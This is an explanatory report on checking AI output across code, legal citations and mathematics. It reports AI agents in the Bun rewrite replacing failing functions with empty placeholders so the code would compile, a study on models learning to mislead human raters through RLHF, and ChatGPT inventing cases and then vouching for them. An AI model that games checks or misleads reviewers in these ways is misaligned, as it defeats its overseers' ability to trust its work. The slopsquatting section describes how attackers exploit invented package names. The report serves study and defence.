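Programmers have several external checks, and each catches different errors:

| Check | What it can catch | The invented function | The wrong total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling (translating the program into a form the machine can run) | Breaches of the language's rules | Caught in strict languages such as Rust, missed in Python | Missed |
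| Running the program | Faults that stop it, on the lines that run | Caught | Missed |
| Automated tests | Wrong results for the inputs in the tests | Caught | Caught only if two different orders in a test share a price |
| Review by another person | Faulty logic, misread requests, poor design | Caught if the reviewer knows the language | Caught if the reviewer notices what goes into the set |
| Security analysis | Weaknesses an attacker could use | Usually missed | Missed |

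An automated test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a test of the example lists A1, A2 twice and A4, but leaves out A3. The expected total is 100 and the faulty code returns 100, so the test passes, even though it was meant to check that repeats count only once. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of, whereas a machine-checked proof can cover every input.

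Willison says that neither careful review nor comprehensive tests can prove that code does the right thing, and that people have to run it themselves. Running it by hand also covers only a few inputs, but the person running it knows what they wanted, which the tests may not reflect.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that checking generated code would always be quicker than writing it. Willison tells people who say the same that they need more practice reading other people's code. That may be fair to professionals, but it doesn't help a chatbot user who can't program.

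### When tests are wrong

AI developers test how well their models can program. One of the best-known collections of test problems is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem has a description of a fault and a set of hidden tests. Some tests fail until the fault is fixed, and others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%:

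- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests looked for a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned, so correct solutions without it failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.
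- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

These percentages don't apply to the whole collection, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of all 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI included it, so even careful people can miss many flaws when checking tests.

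Tests can also accept wrong solutions. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder collection, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited its 731 public problems too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some have tests that cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the problems. A review of the same flagged problems by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, put the figure at 4.1%.

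The two mistakes can cancel out in an accuracy score. Let e again be the error rate, a the share of right programs that the tests reject and b the share of wrong programs that they accept. The share of programs that pass is

(1 − e)(1 − a) + eb.

Suppose 40% of programs are wrong, and the tests reject 10% of the right ones and accept 15% of the wrong ones. Then 54% + 6% = 60% of programs pass, which equals the true accuracy. But 15% of the failing programs are right, and 10% of the passing ones are wrong. A developer comparing models might be content with this score, but someone relying on a single passing program still faces that 10% risk.

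METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how often maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, would accept AI-written code that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scored the AI's changes relative to that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

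Some of the rejections were for code quality, such as ignoring a project's style, and others were for a fix that didn't work or that broke something else. The rejections therefore don't show that half of the passing programs were wrong. Style matters very little to a chatbot user who needs a script once. The maintainers also worked without the automated tools they normally use. METR points out that the AI systems had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the latest it tested, might do better.

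The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes, though projects had already accepted all of them. Since reviewers can disagree this much about the same code, review by one person is also an imperfect check.

### Invented packages

Willison's argument has an important exception. Programs often depend on packages, which are software that other people have published. Python programmers usually download them from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. If a chatbot invents a package name, the installation normally fails and the error is obvious. But anyone can register an unused name, and if an attacker registers the one the chatbot invented, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the user's machine.

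Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It resembles typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular packages and wait for typing mistakes. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) explains that a slopsquatter instead registers names that a language model has led developers to type.

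The attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly. *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) reports that 21.7% of the packages suggested by open-source models didn't exist, compared with 5.2% for commercial models such as GPT-4. When researchers repeated the prompts, 43% of the invented names came up consistently. An attacker can therefore ask a model common programming questions, collect the names it invents and register them. The rates for GPT-4 are weak evidence about today's models, but an attacker needs only a few names that recur.

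The security company Aikido describes two cases. In one, a researcher called Lanyado registered `huggingface-cli`, a name that models had invented, and published a harmless package under it. The package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the installation command into the instructions for one of its projects. In the other, Aikido's researcher Charlie Eriksen registered `react-codeshift` in January 2026 before anyone else could. The name seems to combine the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Nobody had planted it, but AI agents were already trying to run it.

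Checking that a package exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a program built to detect invented packages in code from AI models. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, as poor-quality packages with names like those of well-known projects. A simple search would have found these packages, and nothing would have seemed wrong. The program caught them by checking their names and their details on PyPI, including signs that a package was a low-quality copy.

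Running a program that uses a hostile package, even just to see whether it works, can cause the harm the user was trying to avoid. The user therefore has to find out who publishes the package before installing it, which is harder when someone or something else does the installing. *PackMonitor* (2026) explains that an automated coding agent that installs a hostile package may let the attacker's code steal data or reach other systems.

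### How researchers check AI code

Many people who program, including many scientists, have no training in software development. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts from a survey in July and August 2025. Each account described a recent task, how the researcher had used an AI tool for it and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues left out 21 accounts that were too vague and classified the checks in the other 506. Nearly all the respondents were in the United States, half had programmed for six years or less, and most used ChatGPT.

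| Check reported | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Relying on intuition or knowledge of the subject | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Using automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
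| Asking a colleague to review it | 2.0% |
| Checking the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asking a different AI | 0.4% |

An account could mention several checks, and the figures are probably low because people don't write down everything they do. O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the researcher clearly meant automated tests. Even so, running the code was by far the most common check, and it is the one that can't reveal the missing 35 in the example.

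How much a researcher can learn from running the code depends on the task. When a researcher wants thicker lines on a chart, looking at the chart is probably enough, and several respondents said so. The most common task was preparing data, where a faulty program can produce a table that looks normal. Of 121 accounts of that task, 26 mentioned only running the code. Some researchers were more careful. One tested the code on two small files for which the right answer was easy to work out, which would catch the wrong total if two orders in the files had the same price.

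Of 88 accounts of debugging, 31 mentioned only running the code, usually to see whether the error message had gone. This is Willison's method, and it works when the message was the only problem. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that a change can remove a message while altering a part of the program that was working, and they couldn't tell from the accounts how often this happened.

Respondents also rated their confidence, from 1 to 5, that they could evaluate the AI's output. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between this confidence and which checks, or how many, people reported. It was more closely related to people's confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30). People with less than about four years' programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while more experienced people tended to trust themselves more, but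 both groups reported much the same checks.

The link may be missing because short written answers are too crude to reveal it, or because trust in the tool partly replaces checking. The survey can't settle which explanation is right. It also didn't examine the code, so it can't show how many errors people missed. The respondents who felt most sure of their evaluations may have had good reason for their confidence.

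O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI. A hand calculation, a trusted earlier program or a colleague's review does this, but running the code, looking at its output or asking the same AI to explain it does not. This distinction is more useful to someone without a test suite than advice to write one. For example, someone whose program totals orders could add up a short list by hand, including two orders at the same price, and compare the result with the program's.

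### Half a million lines and one engineer

When the survey took place, few researchers were using AI agents that write, run and correct code by themselves. In 2026 these agents can produce far more code than one person can read. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, used them to translate all of it from the programming language Zig to Rust, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

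The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner supervised about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time. He merged the result 11 days after they started, adding just over a million lines to the project. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, Sumner works there, and he used a model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, so he has an interest in the project looking successful.

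Sumner read a lot of the code, comparing the old and new versions side by side, but he couldn't have read all of it closely in that time. He relied mostly on other checks:

- Bun already had a large collection of tests, with 1.39 million individual comparisons on one of the systems it supports. The tests were in TypeScript, not Zig, so they worked on the new version too. He merged the code only when every test passed on all six systems, and he confirmed that none had been skipped.
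- The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through as a list.
- Two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change and not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
- After the merge, Claude did 11 rounds of security review. Another program ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times on generated inputs. This led to about 15 corrections, which people reviewed.

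The AI reviewers caught errors that the compiler had accepted. In one case, one part of the program released memory that another part was still using, and the program would then have released it again. Sumner also had to check that the agents were solving the right problem. When he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, so the code compiled but no longer did anything useful. He changed the instructions so that reviewers would reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

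The new version still introduced 19 known faults, all since corrected. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig and Rust code both put an important step inside an `assert`, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig runs that step in every version of the program. Rust's `debug_assert!` removes the whole line from the version users get, so some web pages stopped updating during development, although the version programmers use for testing worked correctly. Another fault printed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`.

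That is one known fault for about every 28,000 lines of the original, which is impressive, though the count leaves out faults that nobody has found. Sumner also lists 128 faults in the last Zig version that the new version corrects. The new version is in wide use, too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on it since June 2026. Willison (2026) confirmed this by inspecting his copy on 19 July, when Bun hadn't yet made a full public release of the new version.

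Bun was an unusually easy program to check, because the old version defined what the new one should do, and people had spent years writing tests for it. Those tests are the kind of outside evidence that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. A person who asks a chatbot for a new program has neither an old version nor a million comparisons, and tests the chatbot writes for its own code may repeat any misunderstanding of the request. The AI reviews are also weaker evidence than the tests, because the reviewers, though separate from the copies that wrote the code, were the same model and may have missed the same errors.

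## Invented citations in court filings

A chatbot gives no error message when it invents a court case. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and each citation tells the reader where to find the decision. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, which prints decisions of the American federal appeals courts. A reader can't tell from the citation alone whether the case exists, but looking it up usually takes only a minute or two. Courts expect lawyers to check, and since 2023 judges have caught hundreds who didn't.

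### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and they needed earlier decisions to support this. The judge described what they did in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023).

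Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always worked in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it replied with general statements and no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for more cases. He worded each request as though such cases existed, and each time ChatGPT made some up. Schwartz wrote the brief from its summaries and excerpts, without the full text of any of these decisions.

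He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but hadn't opened any of the cases. The firm filed it on 1 March 2023, and the errors came out over the next three months:

- On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find most of the cases, and that the few they had found didn't support the points.
- The judge searched too, without success, and in April ordered LoDuca to file copies of the decisions.
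- On 25 April, LoDuca filed excerpts that Schwartz had put together. ChatGPT had written these as well.
- On 4 May, the judge ordered LoDuca to show why he shouldn't face a penalty.
- On 25 May, Schwartz admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT.

Schwartz had looked for some of the cases outside ChatGPT. He found two through the research service but couldn't find *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Castel couldn't tell whether he did this before the March filing or only before the April one. Schwartz said he had assumed that *Varghese* was unpublished or hard to access. That would be a reasonable guess for some decisions, but the brief gave a volume and page for *Varghese*, and a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*, appears there in the Federal Reporter.

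He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. It answered that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. His first account implied that these answers had reassured him. In his second, he said he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel counted the contradiction against him. On either account, Schwartz was checking the citation with the tool that had produced it. O'Brien and colleagues' question about code also applies here: does a check bring in evidence from outside the exchange?

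Reading the excerpts filed in April could have shown that they were invented, though reading the citations could not. *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death, becomes a claim by another man who missed a flight because of overbooking, and ends without a conclusion. Castel wrote that reading just its opening passages would have exposed it. Another fake decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

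Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and said the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April. Correcting the error after the filing meant confessing to a judge instead of just deleting a line, which gave Schwartz a reason not to look too closely.

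### What Charlotin's database can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches law in Paris, started a public database of such cases in 2025. It held 712 decisions at the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

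Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI system made up. Most of these decisions concern citations. The database leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that Charlotin calls judgment calls. It isn't meant to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

About 60% of the American entries concern people representing themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer in October 2026. The yearly number rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of these lawyers received only a warning, not a penalty.

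These figures can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many of those contain errors. A case enters the database only if somebody notices the error, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Counts of known cases also vary by source. In early June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while LexisNexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

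The total also doesn't show whether the problem is getting better. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, a decline that Charlotin attributes to better AI models and tools. He thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. But the counts for the latest quarters may be incomplete. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, while Robert gives only 117 cases for the fourth quarter so far, which suggests that Charlotin is still adding older decisions. A separate Canadian database had 104 decisions from 2025 and 146 from January to September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). A fall in the number of cases could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to catch.

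### One search, one document, one judgment

The errors in these filings differ in what it takes to find them. The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 known errors, and Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives the shares:

| Error | How to find it | What that takes | Share of known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Look up the citation | One search | 53% |
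| The quotation is false | Open the case and search for the words | The full text | 20% |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Read the case and compare it with the argument | Time and legal knowledge | 26% |

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, is an example of the first. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes how a lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. He had AI review the brief three times but never checked the citations himself. When the judge asked for an explanation, his reply contained another false citation, and so did another brief he filed while the matter was pending. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against the client because the lawyer hadn't made these checks, which the client couldn't reasonably have made. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in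 fees and costs.

Searching for a case by name or number won't expose a false quotation from it, because the case exists. UNC Law Library gives the example of *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms*, in which a federal appeals court in 2026 discussed a lawyer's fake quotation from a real case. The invented *Varghese* decision quotes a passage about the purpose of the Montreal Convention from *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court decision, which it cites correctly. The passage isn't in *Tseng*, but a reader would have to open the decision to find that out.

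The hardest errors to find are citations of real cases that don't support the argument. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing people before it for two years. According to Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026), she had used AI to draft submissions that cited nonexistent cases and nonexistent paragraphs of real judgments. Some of the real cases she cited were irrelevant to her arguments, and others directly contradicted them. Checking only that each case existed would have missed the errors involving real cases.

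Some mismatches are obvious to anyone who opens the cited case. The fake *Varghese* decision cites *In re Rimstat* on the bankruptcy stay, the automatic pause in lawsuits against a bankrupt company, but *Rimstat* is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct. The mismatch with *Kaiser Steel v. W. S. Ranch* is harder to spot because that case does concern a stay, though one that paused a federal case while a state court interpreted its own constitution. Someone skimming for the word "stay" might not notice the difference. Schwartz, whose own lawyers said he was completely unfamiliar with the bankruptcy issue, might have missed it even if he had read the whole decision.

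Two of the cases cited in *Mata* could be found, but that didn't mean they supported the argument. Castel noted that only one of the real authorities in the brief fully supported the point, and another did so in part. Charlotin counts ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Misrepresentation therefore made up 39% of the errors in a filing that a judge had examined closely, compared with LawDistrict's 26%.

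One case proves little, but LawDistrict's shares are doubtful more generally because the errors that are easiest to find are the most likely to be on its list. If courts and opponents caught 90% of invented cases, 60% of false quotations and 30% of misrepresented cases, LawDistrict's shares would imply that misrepresented cases were about 48% of all the errors and invented cases only 33%. These detection rates are made up. The true rates are unknown, so the true mix of errors is also unknown.

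### Checks that nobody made

Most of the known errors therefore can't be spotted by reading alone but are easy to find with an external check. This is a problem for the view that users most need to know whether they can check an answer. Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision, but he said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could invent a case: "I just never thought it could be made up."

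If Schwartz was telling the truth, his mistake was assuming that the error rate was zero, which would make checking pointless. His search for *Varghese* found nothing, which should have exposed the case as fake, but he was so sure it was real that he blamed the search. So the chance of catching an error depends partly on whether the user is prepared to believe the result of a check.

Castel accepted only part of this explanation. Schwartz claimed that until the order of 4 May he still couldn't imagine that ChatGPT had invented multiple cases. Castel rejected that claim because by then Avianca's lawyers, the court and Schwartz himself had all failed to find them. Ignorance also can't explain the false citations in *Flycatcher*, where the lawyer filed two more after the judge had challenged the first ones.

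The cost of checking is another possible explanation. Schwartz's firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, published an analysis of 114 American cases involving lawyers, which found that 90% of the firms were small or had a single lawyer. Such firms may have worse access to databases and fewer people to check a brief. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all filings, or of filings prepared with AI, comes from small firms.

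Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) recounts how an appeals court took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi in October 2026. A law clerk had used AI on an order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted invented legislation and relied on statements from people who don't exist. The judge's court called the errors clerical and said the draft should never have gone on the record. Lack of access to legal sources can't have been the problem in a federal judge's office.

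Lawyers have one advantage over most chatbot users, because the other side has a strong reason to look up their citations. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers found the problem within two weeks. An opponent's check protects the court, but it comes too late for the person who relied on the chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy dispute and never goes to court has no opponent to check the answer.

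### Three possible warnings

Users can easily check whether a case exists, so warning them that invented cases are hard to verify would be wrong and might discourage them from checking. The warning does apply to whether a real case supports an argument, especially for people who represent themselves and may not know how to read a judgment.

The warning "This always needs an external check" fits better, and some courts now require something similar. Since May 2026, Florida's court rules have required filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. The warning also has to say what counts as a check. Schwartz asked ChatGPT, and the lawyer in *Flycatcher* ran three rounds of AI review, so both could have claimed to have checked. A user needs to find the case in a source that doesn't depend on the chatbot, then open it and read the cited passage.

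Fake citations can cause errors even in legal databases. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his opinion as an example, and according to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and LexisNexis both initially included its full text, with links to the cases it cited. They removed the text within days. Both databases have also occasionally linked a fake citation to the real case at the same volume and page, which a careless reader could mistake for confirmation.

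The third warning, "this is often wrong", needs an error rate, but the published ones are old. Law360 Canada's *Prevalence of AI hallucinations in the legal context* reports a study in which early chatbots hallucinated on 69% to 88% of legal questions. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found rates of 17% to 33% for research tools made for lawyers, which look up documents before answering. Both studies measured wrong answers to test questions, not the share of citations that were invented. Current systems probably do better, though lawyers' own tools still cause trouble. Vaquill describes a 2026 case in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The 14 invented cases out of 60 in *Flycatcher* can't serve as a rate either, because we know about the brief only because it was so bad.

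How much the missing error rate matters depends on how long the check takes. Suppose that looking up a citation takes 2 minutes and always exposes an invented case, that deleting one takes 10 minutes, and that a missed one causes 40 hours of trouble. Looking up citations then saves time overall if more than about 1 in 1,200 is invented. Any plausible rate is higher than that, so the lawyer only has to know that it isn't zero. Now suppose that reading a case properly takes 30 minutes and exposes 70% of misrepresentations, with the same time lost to fixing or missing an error. Reading then saves time only if more than about 1 citation in 56 misrepresents its case. For a brief with 60 citations, looking them all up takes 2 hours and reading the cases takes 30, so a lawyer deciding whether to read them would want to know whether the tool misrepresents 1 case in 20 or 1 in 200.

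Knowing that errors are possible isn't always enough. When *Mata* happened, Willison suspected that the publicity would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called that assumption naive. Some lawyers may well have learned from the case, but the database wouldn't show it because it has no entries for people who checked their citations. Those who kept filing invented cases in 2025 and 2026 had either missed a well-publicized warning or not acted on it.

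## Mathematical answers: better models, less visible errors

In 2022 Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that chatbots' mistakes were getting harder to spot as chatbots improved, but they had no data. Mathematics is a good subject for testing this because many problems have one right answer that researchers can compare with the chatbot's, and chatbots usually show their working, which readers can inspect.

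### Evidence from 2024

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM project. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and did clerical tasks such as adjusting a timetable. The researchers also asked people how hard such questions looked and used the replies to rate each question's difficulty.

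Larger models and models trained further to follow instructions got more answers right. But they still failed on some questions that people found easy. They also gave more wrong answers than the early models, which often produced text that was clearly not an answer.

In a second study, people judged whether the models' answers were right. The researchers looked for a level of difficulty at which either the models rarely made mistakes or people caught them. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. Zhou and colleagues give an example from o1-preview, an OpenAI model too new for the main study. It unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy", an error anyone can catch by counting the m's.

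These models are now old, and the main study left out systems that use tools such as calculators or that reason at length before answering. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often today's chatbots get sums wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) investigates a possible cause, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is a common way of training chatbots. People rate answers, and the model learns to produce answers that would get high ratings. If the raters can't spot an error, a convincing wrong answer gets as high a rating as a right one.

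Wen and colleagues trained small models in this way and asked people to judge their answers, with 3 minutes for each question about a long text and 10 minutes for each program. After the training, people accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers in one reading experiment, up from 41.0%, and 70.2% in another, up from 46.7%. They accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't have come from the models correcting errors that were easy to spot. The models' accuracy barely changed.

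However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiments had serious faults. In the reading experiments, the software cut the texts so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The program that scored its answers never saw the text. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing but not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one reading experiment with the full texts and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on people's approval can reward misleading answers. But the figures from Wen and colleagues are weak evidence of how much this happens in ordinary chatbots.

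### A score for justifications

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's working, or justification, helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater, either a person or another language model, first judges an answer without the working. A rater then judges the same answer with it.

The first judgment sorts the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly. For each cell, the researchers calculate the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the justification in view. Their score, v_bal, short for "balanced verifiability", is the average of the four shares. The following example uses invented numbers for 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong:

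| The answer is | Judged without the justification | Answers | Judged correctly with the justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Right | Accepted | 70 | 63 | 0.90 |

The rater's v_bal is (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.675. The rater judged 82 of 100 answers correctly, but a rater who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 80 correctly while missing all 20 errors. That second rater's v_bal would be (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, the same as random guessing. Zhu and colleagues give the two wrong-answer cells half the weight because, when a model is usually right, an ordinary average barely measures whether the reader can spot errors.

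The balance has a drawback, because a justification that only reassures readers about right answers raises v_bal without exposing any errors. The score also doesn't show how many errors users will miss, because that depends on how many answers are wrong and how those wrong answers divide between their two cells.

### Students and language models as judges

Zhu and colleagues had 19 university students judge answers to 40 problems from MATH500, a collection of competition mathematics. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers with their justifications and eight others without, spending about three minutes on each. The students had already passed a test in spotting errors, and they earned more for judging accurately. They weren't allowed scratch paper or calculators.

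Students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it. Each figure is based on about 150 judgments, so the difference is about four judgments, too few to show that the justifications did harm. There is no sign that they helped either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students could already work out most of what the justifications contained.

This study used three small commercial language models as raters (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and didn't compare strong models with weak ones. The raters' agreement with the students was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call this high, though by the usual conventions it is moderate.

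The models read the justifications without reasoning first, because this matched the students best. With reasoning, they judged 90.8% of the 40 answers correctly, compared with 84.8% without it. The results below therefore reflect something like a quick read, and a careful reader might catch more errors.

### Are the errors of better models harder to see?

Zhu and colleagues followed a small open model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training. The model first learned from example answers, then went through preference training, where it learned from pairs of answers to produce the kind that was preferred. Preference training raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 65.9% to 82.2%. Some of its wrong answers fooled raters who saw no justification, and the share of these that raters caught by reading the justification fell from 71.7% to 60.2%.

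Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all answers more fluent, so the wrong ones look more convincing. Another possible explanation is the difficulty of the questions. The second version got many more right, and those it still got wrong were probably harder, with errors that are harder to see in anybody's working. Unlike Wen and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues didn't limit the comparison to questions that both versions got wrong. Which explanation is right matters to developers, who could change the training, but users have trouble seeing the errors in either case.

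The size of the fall is also uncertain. It was much smaller on MATH500, from 0.626 to 0.602. On GSM8K, the finished Tulu model has three different scores for the same cell in different parts of the paper (0.656, 0.506 and 0.424), and they differ by more than the fall itself.

The researchers then compared seven models. On GSM8K, the three small models answered 75% to 88% of the questions correctly and had v_bal scores of 0.76 to 0.80. The other four answered 93% to 98% correctly but scored only 0.57 to 0.65, and nearly all of the difference was in the wrong-answer cells. Zhu and colleagues describe the same trend in all five of their question sets. It is less clear on MATH500, where Llama4-Maverick answered 90.3% correctly and also had the best v_bal score, 0.833. A more accurate model therefore doesn't necessarily make errors that are harder to see.

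None of the seven is among the strongest systems available in late 2026, and the results for the most accurate ones rest on very few errors. The researchers used 200 questions from each collection, so a model that is right 98% of the time leaves about four wrong answers to study. Some of those may be correct. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on most of the test collections it examined, the majority of models' apparent errors came from wrong answer keys or bad questions. When the key is wrong and the model is right, v_bal counts a rater who accepts the model's answer as having missed an error.

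### Missed errors per 100 answers

As with the rare targets in baggage screening, people can miss a larger share of the errors and still miss fewer in total. Zhu and colleagues don't say how the wrong answers divide between the two cells, so their figures give only a range for the number missed. The low end assumes that all the wrong answers belong in the cell where raters caught more, and the high end assumes the opposite. The ranges are approximate because the published scores are averages over three raters. For MATH500 they are:

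| Model | Wrong per 100 answers | v_bal | Share of wrong answers caught | Missed per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 67.1 | 0.765 | 71–91% | 6.2–19.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.5 | 0.764 | 62–80% | 10.5–20.4 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 51.2 | 0.782 | 61–87% | 6.6–20.2 |
| Grok-4 | 21.3 | 0.765 | 52–73% | 5.7–10.3 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 9.7 | 0.833 | 78–81% | 1.8–2.1 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 2.0 | 0.516 | 0–18% | 1.7–2.0 |
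| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.5 | 0.567 | 1–29% | 1.1–1.5 |

Raters missed far fewer errors from the three most accurate models than from the three least accurate, although they caught almost none of the errors made by Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. Readers can't miss more errors than a model makes, so if they miss 4 errors per 100 answers from an old model, they will miss fewer from a new model that makes only 3, even if they catch none of them.

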